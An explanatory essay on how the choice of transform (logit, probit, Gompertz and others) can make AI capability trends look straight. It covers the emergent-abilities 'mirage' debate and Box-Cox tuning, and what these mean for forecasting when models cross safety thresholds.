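# Whether straight-line AI capability trends are produced by the choice of scale

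## Pass rates, transforms and the lines drawn through them

AI capability forecasters try to estimate when AI models will be able to do things they cannot do yet. They often extrapolate, plotting test results from successive models against release date and extending the trend. The forecasts matter most where a developer or a government has marked some level of ability as dangerous. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), sets such a capability threshold at the point where access to an AI model would make someone much better able to cause severe harm than existing tools do. The practical question is when a model will reach such a threshold.

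Some rules require developers to estimate that date. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that offer the most advanced AI models in the EU, must estimate when they expect to exceed the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached so far. They can give a range or a probability distribution, but they must state their assumptions. The date also matters because precautions take time to build. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written for a hypothetical developer by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under this framework, a model reaches one of the tiers if it succeeds half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts eight hours or more. The developer must strengthen its defences against theft before it develops such a model,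 so it needs to predict when its models will reach that tier.

Other thresholds are rates of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three large developers word their thresholds for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, while Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress. The paper proposes a common minimum of five times the trend rate for at least three months, measured with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one scale. Using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, Anterola and colleagues calculated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model of April 2026, improved on its predecessors at 2.7 times the earlier rate, well below the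 proposed minimum. Their formula assumes that the score rises in a straight line, and they advise taking the logarithm first if it grows exponentially. So even when a threshold is a rate of progress, someone has to choose the scale before anyone can tell whether an AI model has crossed it.

### Why raw pass rates extrapolate badly

AI capability trends are usually built from pass rates, the share of attempts or tasks on which a model succeeds. Suppose the best AI model passes 20% of a benchmark one January and 40% the next. A straight line through those two points rises 20 percentage points a year. It reaches 100% three years after the second test and an impossible 120% a year later.

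Pass rates tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time, so a straight line can mislead well before scores reach 100%. Scores rise slowly while nearly every task is too hard, quickly through the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. A line fitted to the early scores therefore underestimates the middle ones, and a line fitted to the middle scores overestimates the final ones.

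The ends of the scale aren't always clear, either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that guessing earns about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions, while mistakes in a benchmark can keep even a perfect AI model below 100%. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, allows scores above 1, so Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) had to choose a ceiling before they could fit a curve to it in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used 1.67, an average of the estimated maximum for each task.

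According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, AI models have come close to the maximum score within months on many benchmarks whose designers expected them to last for years. After that, scores barely move, however much the models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, describes the abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

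### Four transforms

Forecasters get around the bounds on pass rates by applying a transform, a strictly increasing function that converts a score into a number on another scale. The transforms used here map the interval between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The most common is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. A pass rate of 50% means even odds, so its logit is ln 1, which is 0. A pass rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so its logit is ln 9, or about 2.20.

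The table gives the logit and three alternatives, each with the inverse function that turns the new number x back into a pass rate p. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under the bell curve to the left of a given point.

| Transform | From pass rate to new scale | Back to pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | ln(p/(1−p)) | 1/(1+e^(−x)) |
| Probit (inverse normal) | Φ⁻¹(p) | Φ(x) |
| Complementary log-log | ln(−ln(1−p)) | 1 − exp(−e^x) |
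| Gompertz | −ln(−ln p) | exp(−e^(−x)) |

All four turn an S-shaped rise into something closer to a line, but they space the pass rates differently:

| Transform | p = 0.01 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4.60 | −2.20 | 0.00 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Probit | −2.33 | −1.28 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Complementary log-log | −4.60 | −2.25 | −0.37 | 0.83 | 1.53 |
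| Gompertz | −1.53 | −0.83 | 0.37 | 2.25 | 4.60 |

The logit and the probit treat success and failure symmetrically. The complementary log-log spreads out low pass rates and compresses high ones. The Gompertz form does the opposite, and its row is the complementary log-log row in reverse order with the signs changed.

Some of the differences in the table are only changes of unit and zero point, which keep a straight line straight. Such a change is called affine. It multiplies every value by a positive constant and adds a constant, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. Multiplying every probit by about 1.71 makes it match the logit at 10%, 50% and 90%, but at 99% the rescaled probit is 3.99 and the logit is 4.60. No affine change can make the two agree at every pass rate.

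Suppose that progress is a straight line on the transformed scale, and that the pass rate takes 12 months to climb from 50% to 90%. The climb from 90% to 99% then takes about 13 months on the logit scale, 10 on the probit scale, 7 on the complementary log-log scale and 15 on the Gompertz scale. The choice of scale hardly matters near 50%. If the step from 40% to 50% takes 12 months, the step from 50% to 60% takes between 11 and 13 on all four scales. Scores around 50% therefore do little to tell the transforms apart, but a forecast of near-perfect reliability depends heavily on the choice of transform. The choice also matters a lot for pass rates near zero, where a new ability would first show up.

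### Ability and the success curve

Transforming one benchmark does not help with AI models that took different tests. For that, researchers fit a statistical model, an equation with adjustable numbers, to all the results at once. It assigns each AI model an ability and each task or benchmark a difficulty:

success probability = S(a(ability − difficulty))

Here S is the success curve, the assumed function that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability. Statisticians call it the inverse link or response function. The positive number a sets how sharply success rises as the gap grows.

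If S is the logistic curve (the inverse of the logit), a = 2 and the difficulty is 1, an AI model with ability 1 succeeds 50% of the time. At ability 1.5, the expression in the outer brackets is 2 × (1.5 − 1) = 1, and S(1) is about 73%. Ability 2 gives 88% and ability 2.5 gives 95%. Equal steps in ability therefore raise the pass rate by 23 percentage points, then 15, then 7.

Ho and colleagues use this equation for whole benchmarks, with a separate value of a for each. They started from the idea that a score rises roughly in proportion to ability unless the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard. A sigmoid (an S-shaped curve, here the logistic) smooths the corners where the line flattens at each end. They also tried a straight ramp clipped at 0 and 1, which fitted their data about as well. METR's time horizons, the human completion times of tasks on which an AI model is estimated to succeed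 half the time, are also based on a logistic curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses human completion time as the measure of difficulty.

Applying the inverse of S to the success probability gives a(ability − difficulty), which on a single fixed test is an affine function of ability. Assuming a logistic success curve therefore amounts to choosing the logit transform, and assuming a normal one amounts to choosing the probit. The zero and unit of the ability scale can be chosen freely. Ho and colleagues set them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A different anchor would change the numbers on the axis, but a straight line would stay straight.

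### From scores to a date

With these pieces the forecasting chain is short. Here it is for the invented benchmark with pass rates of 20% and 40%:

1. Collect the scores: 20% one January, 40% the next.
2. Transform them. The logits are −1.39 and −0.41.
3. Draw a straight line against date. It rises by 0.98 a year.
4. Extend the line. In the next three Januaries it stands at 0.58, 1.56 and 2.54.
5. Convert back. The forecast pass rates are 64%, 83% and 93%, and the line crosses a threshold of 90% about two years and eight months after the second test.

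If the threshold is already on the ability scale, the forecaster can skip the last conversion and read the date directly from the trend line. Forecasters can also work in the other direction and convert a model's ability into time ahead of or behind the trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one ability scale and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. A figure like this is the model's vertical distance from the trend line divided by the line's slope.

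Pimpale and colleagues applied the chain to real benchmarks in February 2025. In their simplest version, the benchmark score is a logistic function of release date, so its logit follows a straight line. For their main forecasts, they added an ability scale between date and score. They used the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. They fitted a straight line from release date to Elo, using only AI models that had set a new high when they came out, and then a sigmoid from Elo to benchmark score, using all the AI models they had. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, they forecast scores in January 2026 of 54% for AI models in a simple test setup and 87% for the best setups. They also calculated when each line would reach 90%.

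Those two forecasts differ because they start from different scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own plain set of tools and 62.2% with the best publicly known set. No transform can remove that difference, so a forecaster has to decide which setup the threshold refers to before doing any calculations.

Two separate choices follow. The first is the transform, or equivalently the success curve, which sets how far apart the pass rates lie. The second is the trend shape, meaning whether the curve fitted to ability over time is straight, accelerating or levelling off. Choosing the logit does not require a straight line, since one can also fit a bending curve to logits.

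A dispute over METR's time horizons shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. METR fits an exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits a curve that levels off. The two projections stay close until early July 2026, after which METR's climbs ever faster and the other flattens. METR objects that the early part of a levelling-off curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. That is a fair objection to any particular ceiling, but it does not show that no ceiling exists.

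Forecasters who trust the straight line can point out that Ho and colleagues did not use dates in their fit, yet the estimated abilities still rose linearly with time. The objection is that every steadily rising curve has a transform that straightens it, so the straightness may come from the scale and not from the AI models.

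## Why any rising curve can be made straight, and what follows

The objection rests on a short piece of mathematics. Let F be the curve that gives the score at each date t, so that score = F(t). Assume that F has no gaps and always rises (in mathematical terms, that it is continuous and strictly increasing). Then AI models reach each score on exactly one date, and F has an inverse, F⁻¹, which turns a score back into its date. Use that inverse as the transform:

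F⁻¹(score) = F⁻¹(F(t)) = t

The transformed score is the date, so a plot of it against the date is a straight line with a slope of 1. The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to AI, so the same method would also straighten a plot of a growing child's height over time.

Suppose the best pass rates on an invented benchmark in five successive Januaries are 5%, 9%, 30%, 42% and 60%. The yearly gains are uneven, at 4, 21, 12 and 18 percentage points. A forecaster can still define a transform that maps 5% to 0, 9% to 1, 30% to 2, 42% to 3 and 60% to 4, with any rising curve connecting those points. On that scale, the pass rate rises by exactly one unit every year.

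F⁻¹ is the only transform that makes the curve straight, apart from changes of zero and unit. If another transform h also gives a straight line, then h(F(t)) = a + bt for some constants a and b, with b > 0. AI models reached each score s in the record on date t = F⁻¹(s), so h(s) = a + bF⁻¹(s), which is F⁻¹ with a different zero and unit.

The transform is unique only up to the highest score so far, which is 60% in the example. Above that, it just has to keep rising. One version might send 90% to 5 and another to 9. Both turn the five known scores into the same straight line, but the first puts 90% one year after the last test and the second puts it five years after. A forecast of higher scores therefore depends on the part of the transform that the data don't determine. Forecasters who use the logit take that part from its formula, so they need a reason to think the formula still applies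 there.

Unlike F, real scores scatter, and they sometimes fall or stay flat. No increasing transform can turn a fall or a flat stretch into a rise. Forecasters often remove the falls by plotting only AI models that set a new record, as Pimpale and colleagues did with their Elo ratings. The scatter remains, so in practice the proof applies to a smooth curve through the points.

### One forecast on two scales

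A forecast combines a transform h with a trend shape m(t), the curve on the transformed scale, and predicts the score h⁻¹(m(t)). On the scale of any other transform k, the trend n(t) = k(h⁻¹(m(t))) gives the same prediction at every date, because k⁻¹(n(t)) = h⁻¹(m(t)). Any forecast on one scale can therefore be reproduced exactly on every other scale, usually with a different trend shape.

For example, take a straight line on the logit scale and call its height x. On the complementary log-log scale, the same pass rates have the height ln(ln(1 + eˣ)). When x is far below zero, this is almost equal to x, so the curve starts out nearly straight. When x is large, it is close to ln x, so the curve flattens. A forecaster using the logit scale could therefore describe progress as steady while one using the complementary log-log scale describes it as slowing down, even though both predict the same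 pass rate for every date.

Two forecasters who plot the same pass rates on different scales disagree only if both insist on a straight line. Suppose the pass rate is 50% this January and 90% next January. The logit rises from 0 to 2.20, and another equal step takes it to 4.39, or 98.8%. The complementary log-log value rises from −0.37 to 0.83, and another equal step takes it to 2.03, or 99.95%. So for the third January, the forecaster using the logit scale expects about one failure in 82 attempts, while the forecaster using the complementary log-log scale expects about one in 2,100, a failure rate about 26 times lower.

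This is why "AI progress is linear" and "AI progress is accelerating" can both be true of the same results. METR's trend is exponential in minutes and linear in the logarithm of minutes, and the forecast is the same either way.

### Where the sceptical argument holds

The sceptic's case against straight capability trends has three steps:

1. For any steadily rising series, some transform makes it straight.
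2. The scores alone do not show which transform is right.
3. So a straight line is no evidence about how AI is progressing.

The proof above establishes step 1. Step 2 follows from the twin forecasts, because two descriptions that predict identical scores fit any set of scores equally well. Whether step 3 follows depends on where the transform came from.

An observation supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. If the forecaster built the transform from the series itself, the line would have come out straight whatever the AI models did, so its straightness is not evidence about them. Any other five rising numbers in place of the example's pass rates would produce the same line once the transform was rebuilt. The line also looks simpler than it is, because it has only two adjustable numbers, a slope and a starting height, while the transform behind it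 has one for every data point.

A straight line is evidence if the forecaster chose the transform for reasons other than straightening the data. On the logit scale, the five pass rates rise by 0.63, 1.47, 0.52 and 0.73, which is far from a straight line. If they had been 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%, their logits would have risen by about 1 each year. The sceptic is right that some transform would have straightened that series anyway, but most rising series would not be straight on the logit scale.

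That evidence concerns the shape of F. It supports the view that pass rates followed a logistic curve over time, which gives some reason to expect the next score to lie on the same curve. It does not show that equal steps on the logit scale are equal gains in ability, which is a separate question about measurement. The evidence can also be weak, because any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. A straight line through scores near 50% would support all four common transforms about equally.

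Much forecasting falls between these cases, because researchers usually choose from a few standard transforms after seeing some of the data. Choosing from four transforms gives them far less freedom than designing one to fit the data, but still some.

### One transform for two series

The trick is much harder to pull off with two series at once. Suppose a single transform h straightens both F₁ and F₂:

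h(F₁(t)) = a₁ + b₁t and h(F₂(t)) = a₂ + b₂t

Undoing the transform in the second equation gives F₂(t) = h⁻¹(a₂ + b₂t). The first equation shows that h⁻¹(a₁ + b₁u) is F₁(u) for any date u. To combine them, choose u so that a₁ + b₁u equals a₂ + b₂t:

F₂(t) = F₁(c + dt), where c = (a₂ − a₁)/b₁ and d = b₂/b₁

So F₂ must be the same curve as F₁, moved earlier or later and stretched or squeezed in time. Conversely, if F₂ is such a copy of F₁, the transform that straightens one also straightens the other.

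Anyone can check this without choosing a transform. List the dates on which the two series reached the same scores, and plot one set of dates against the other. The points must lie on a straight line. The check needs at least three shared scores, since a line fits any two points. Here are three invented series, with the month in which each reached a given pass rate:

| Pass rate | Series A | Series B | Series C |
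|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 60% | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 21 |

A and B pass because every month in column B is 6 plus half the month in column A, so B is the same curve, started six months later and run at twice the speed. A and C fail because no transform can straighten both. In series A, the step from 40% to 60% took 0.6 times as long as the step from 20% to 40%, so a transform that straightens A must make the upper step 0.6 times as wide as the lower one. The two steps took equally long in series C, so a transform that straightens C must make them equally wide.

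However, B and C differ by only two months at a single pass rate. AI models come out at irregular intervals and benchmark scores contain errors, so with real data a gap that small could easily be noise. Passing the test convincingly requires many shared scores over a wide range.

The test also requires the ranges of the two series to overlap. If one series runs from 5% to 40% and the other from 50% to 90%, a forecaster can use the inverse of the first curve below 40% and the inverse of the second above 50%. This makes both series straight without testing anything.

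Researchers in educational testing have studied when a single transform can make a set of curves parallel, meaning that they stay a fixed distance apart but need not be straight. Levine's *Transformations Which Render Curves Parallel* (1968) proves that, under general conditions, any two transforms that do this are related by a linear transformation. Enough curves could therefore fix the scale, up to its zero and unit, without any assumption about the trend. Whether the trend is straight on that scale would then be a factual question. Levine's *Transforming a Family of Curves into a Family of Curves With a Single Shape* (1976) covers the harder case in which the curves share a shape without being parallel, and shows that it sometimes reduces to the parallel case.

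The horizontal axis can show any other rising quantity instead of the date, such as the computing power used in training. With two such quantities, the check uses a map with one quantity on each axis, as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues showed in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026). They tested AI models of different sizes on maths and exam questions and gave them part of a worked solution as a hint. Accuracy rose with the size of both the model and the hint. If one transform makes accuracy a straight-line function of both sizes, then all the combinations that give 30% accuracy must lie on a straight line on the map, and the line for 60% must be parallel to it. Changing the transform changes the spacing of the labels on these lines but cannot move the lines.

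The lines were roughly parallel in the two families of AI models studied, though more so for some combinations of family and hinting method than for others. A single equation with six adjustable numbers per family missed the measured accuracies by slightly more than 3 percentage points on average, while separate curves for each AI model and each hint level missed by less than 2. So one transform nearly straightens all the curves, but some real curvature remains.

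### The same dispute about sudden jumps

Sceptics about straight lines suspect that the scale hides a bend. AI researchers had already debated the opposite suspicion, that the scale had created a bend.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller AI models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication as its training compute grew by several factors of ten, and then its score jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, but Google's PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict them by extending the scores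 of smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the metric, the rule that turns an AI model's answers into a score. Many of the tasks used exact match, which gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. (A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a digit.) If an AI model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L:

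| Accuracy per token (p) | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The left column rises steadily. The right column stays near zero until p passes 80%, and then the ability seems to appear suddenly. Small tests make the change look even more sudden. At p = 70%, an AI model gives about one correct 20-token answer in 1,250 attempts, so a test with 200 questions will usually record zero. No transform can fix a recorded zero, since its logit is minus infinity.

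For fixed L, p^L is a strictly increasing function of p, so exact match is itself a transform of per-token accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrated their argument with the assumption that the loss per token, −ln p, falls as a power of the AI model's size N. Write this as −ln p = (N/c)^(−β), with c and β positive. Then put the exact-match score on the Gompertz scale:

−ln(−ln p^L) = β ln N − β ln c − ln L

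Plotted against the logarithm of size, this is a straight line for every answer length. A longer answer lowers the line by a fixed amount without changing its slope. The 5-token and 20-token scores therefore pass the two-series check, because they follow the same curve, shifted toward larger AI models for the longer task. Under this assumption, the "jump" is an ordinary S-shaped rise that starts at a larger model size.

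Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea by having four models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match scores showed jumps on answers of four or five digits, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens would need correcting. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. The researchers also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Finally, they deliberately produced a jump in small image-copying networks, which had improved smoothly with size, by counting only the copies whose error fell below a cutoff.

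Their conclusion was modest. They wrote that some claimed jumps appear to be mirages and that nothing in their paper rules out real ones.

### Replies to the mirage argument

Wei and colleagues had raised the problem themselves in 2022. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they showed that small AI models were assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

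Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, added that exact match is often what people care about. If someone asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is no use, and partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Wei also pointed out that nobody had yet used a smooth metric to predict when a jump would come. This second objection is stronger, because a smooth curve that researchers find after the jump has the same weakness as a straight line on a scale chosen to fit the data.

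*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares the jumps to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, expresses the same idea in a formula where an underlying score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of scale, while a test that records only whether the score has passed a cutoff jumps from 0 to 1. The blog post does not conclude that every jump is an illusion, because many reasoning tasks have a series of steps where one mistake ruins the answer. People often can't break a task into its steps until someone has solved it, so smooth progress on each step is little help in predicting success on the whole task.

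The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. Four AI models of increasing size with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on that formula, too low to count as emergent, though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. The survey lists tasks, including French-English translation and transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, on which scores still jump under continuous metrics, which give partial credit.

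### What later work found

Prediction has improved since Wei's challenge. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted one formula to twelve benchmarks: −log(accuracy) = A/C^α, where C is training compute and each benchmark has its own A and α. Taking logarithms again gives a straight line on the Gompertz scale against the logarithm of compute. They fitted the formula to smaller AI models and predicted the accuracy of others trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points.

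They chose the transform after noticing the pattern in an early look at their data. But they could not tailor one formula to twelve benchmarks at once, and they fitted it without using the larger AI models. A more flexible formula had an average error of 2.5 points and did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. The results support a smooth, predictable rise much more clearly than they support the Gompertz scale.

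Krajewski and colleagues excluded from their fit any AI model that scored less than five points above guessing, the range where the disputed jumps begin. Hints help in that range, because an AI model that scores zero on the original questions can score well above zero when given part of the solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their equation to small AI models at every hint level, then set the hint to zero to predict the larger ones. Their median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for the usual method. In a variant where a stronger AI model helped to choose each word, they used AI models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict one trained with a thousand times as many. The larger model scored 25.9% on a set of school maths problems, within 3 points of their forecast. So at least some jumps that look unpredictable on the original scale can be forecast.

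Other jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares scores with pre-training loss, which measures how badly an AI model predicts text like its training data. On two large exam benchmarks, one English and one Chinese, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability they gave the correct option followed the same pattern. If a score is truly flat and then rises, no increasing transform can straighten it, so even step 1 of the sceptical argument fails. The evidence for flatness is imperfect, because another continuous metric, the Brier score, was already improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues caution that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task.

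In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small AI models to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a model's starting state and the order of its training data. At many sizes the results split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums than those in training and one that had not. The split remained under a continuous metric. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Most published curves use one training run per size, so they can show a jump even when the odds of success change smoothly. The jump is still real, because each model either has the skill or lacks it.

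Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside AI models for the cause of sudden gains. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. At the same point, the model learned attention patterns that drew on the relevant earlier tokens. Copying these patterns into the version from just before the jump recovered most of the gain. This is good evidence of a real internal change, but the tasks were elementary and the models had at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

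*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect real changes inside the AI model.

AI capability as a whole can follow a straight line even if single skills improve suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues favour the view that AI models learn many separate skills abruptly and at different times, so the average over all of them improves smoothly. If that is right, a forecaster could correctly extend the trend in a broad index and still be surprised when a particular dangerous ability appears.

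## Choosing the transform before or after seeing the data

A straight line is stronger evidence of a real regularity when the forecaster had less freedom to choose the scale. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rising series with no regularity behind it has a 5% chance of looking straight on any given scale, while a series that really follows a line on that scale has a 90% chance, because noise sometimes hides the pattern. If the forecaster fixed the scale before seeing the data, a straight plot is 18 times as likely with the regularity as without it. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 95% confident that the regularity is real.

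If the forecaster tried four scales and showed the straightest plot, the chance of getting a straight line by luck rises to as much as 20%. The likelihood ratio can then fall to 4.5 and the confidence to 82%. If the forecaster adjusted the scale until the plot was straight, a straight line was certain either way, so the ratio is 1 and the confidence stays at 50%.

The 20% is a worst case. The four common transforms nearly agree for pass rates around 50%, so trying all of them there barely raises the chance that one plot looks straight by luck. Choices other than the transform can matter more. Four transforms, five possible start dates and two rules about which AI models to include make 40 plots. If each has a 5% chance of looking straight by luck, you would expect about two that do.

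Seeing the data first matters only if the data influenced the choice of transform. A forecaster who uses the logit out of habit, without trying other transforms, has used almost none of the freedom to pick one that makes the trend straight, even if the scores were already public.

### A transform with one adjustable number

Between a fixed transform and one designed around the data lies a transform with a single adjustable number. The standard example comes from the statisticians Box and Cox (1964), in *An Analysis of Transformations*. For a positive quantity y, it is

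y^(λ) = (y^λ − 1)/λ, or ln y when λ = 0

The bracketed superscript on the left is a label, not a power. Setting λ = 1 only shifts y by a constant, λ = 1/2 gives a square-root scale, and λ = −1 gives a reciprocal scale. The formula approaches ln y as λ approaches 0, so the family is continuous at λ = 0. METR's logarithm of human minutes is the case λ = 0. If y is the odds of success, p/(1−p), λ = 0 gives the logit.

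Box and Cox's method for choosing λ works like this when the aim is a straight line:

1. Pick a value of λ and transform all n observations.
2. Divide the results by G^(λ−1), where G is the geometric mean of the original observations.
3. Fit a straight line by least squares and add up the squared misses. Call the total S.
4. Repeat for other values of λ, and plot −(n/2) ln(S/n) against λ. The best value is at the peak.
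5. Keep every λ whose height on the plot is within 1.92 of the peak. These values form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Step 2 stops the forecaster from making a fit look better just by shrinking the numbers. With λ = −1, the values 100 and 1,000 become 0.99 and 0.999, so the errors would be tiny even if the line fitted badly.

Box and Cox tried the method on the survival times of 48 animals given three poisons and four treatments. The best λ was −0.75, with an interval from −1.13 to −0.37. They suggested the reciprocal, λ = −1, because it lies inside the interval and has a natural meaning as a rate of dying. They advised against following the formal result blindly. If earlier knowledge suggests a transform, they recommended applying it first and then using the data to check whether it needs changing.

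Their second example shows how much the result can depend on assuming a simple trend. Textile researchers had counted how many cycles of stretching 27 samples of yarn survived, varying the sample's length, the load and the size of the stretch. The method gave λ = −0.06, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.06, which strongly supports the logarithm (λ = 0). But this assumed that the three factors had straight-line effects on the transformed scale. When Box and Cox allowed curved effects, only the scatter of the observations was left to determine λ, since the method also looks for a scale on which the scatter is even and follows a bell curve. The interval widened to between −0.48 and 0.13, which still excluded the raw count (λ = 1) but allowed more alternatives close to the logarithm.

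The straight-line fit to the yarn data was still partly a discovery. On the raw scale, the data needed six extra terms for curvature and for interactions between the factors, but on the logarithmic scale all six were no larger than noise. Adjusting a single number, λ, could not have guaranteed that. A plot of AI capability against date has only one factor, and its main departure from a line is usually a single bend. Adjusting λ can remove that bend by itself, which leaves almost nothing in the data to test whether the trend is really straight.

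### What tuning costs

Peter Bickel and Kjell Doksum argued in *An Analysis of Transformations Revisited* (1981) that analysts were underestimating how much uncertainty estimating λ adds to their results. The estimates of λ and the slope tend to be correlated, so uncertainty about λ can greatly increase uncertainty about the slope.

Suppose, for example, that a quantity measured in minutes rises from 10 to 100 in four years. For each λ, the table describes the line through both measurements and gives the time from the second measurement until the line reaches 1,000 minutes.

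| λ | Slope per year | Minutes at the halfway date | Years until 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 26.9 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 31.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.38 | 37.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.42 | 43.3 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 |

Box and Cox (1981), in *An Analysis of Transformations Revisited, Rebutted*, accepted the mathematics but called the criticism "scientifically irrelevant". They imagined two groups of measurements, one near 995 and one near 1,005, each with a scatter of about 1. The difference is 10 on the original scale and about 0.00001 on a reciprocal scale. Over such a short range, each scale is almost a straight-line function of the other, so the data can't show which is better. The difference "on the true scale" could therefore be practically any number, but there is no reason to report an effect in unknown units. After the rescaling in step 2, the difference is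 close to 10 on both scales.

The reply was right about slopes, because a gain of 0.58 a year means nothing until the reader knows λ. A later paper, *The analysis of transformed data*, also supported the reply, largely because of how analysts should interpret such numbers. But the same argument doesn't defend a forecast date, because 2.2 years and 7.1 years are in the same units and can be compared directly.

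Carroll and Ruppert (1981), in *On prediction and the power transformation family*, avoided the dispute over units by converting every prediction back to the original scale. Estimating λ then usually increased prediction error only modestly. In one simple straight-line case, where the logarithm was the correct scale, it raised the average squared error by at most 50%. However, they assumed that new cases come from the same range as the old ones, and a forecaster extending a trend into the future is always outside that range. In the table, moving λ from −0.25 to 0.25 changes the halfway value by less than 40% but more than triples the wait for 1,000 minutes.

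*Power Transformations When Fitting Theoretical Models to Data* reports that Box and Cox would account for tuning by subtracting one degree of freedom for each adjustable number in the transform, and that Bickel and Doksum disagreed that this was enough. Degrees of freedom are the number of data points minus the number of fitted values. Fitting a slope and a starting height to five scores leaves three, and tuning λ as well leaves two. That adjustment is reasonable when judging how well a line fits the past. For a forecast, it would be safer to repeat the calculation for every λ in the interval and publish the whole range of dates.

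### Why a high R-squared proves little

Forecasters often cite R-squared as evidence for a straight trend. R-squared is the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line fits no better than a flat line at the average score.

Take the curve y = x², with x spread evenly from 1 to 2. Its slope doubles from 2 to 4 over that range, so it is plainly not straight. The best line is y = 3x − 13/6, and its R-squared can be worked out exactly. Write x = 1.5 + u, so that u runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Then

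y = 2.25 + 3u + u²

The straight part, 3u, has a variance of 9/12 = 0.75. The curved part, u², has a variance of 1/180, or about 0.0056, and is uncorrelated with the straight part. With no noise, R-squared is therefore 0.75/0.7556, or about 0.993. The line soon becomes inaccurate outside the range. At x = 4 it gives about 9.8, while the curve is at 16.

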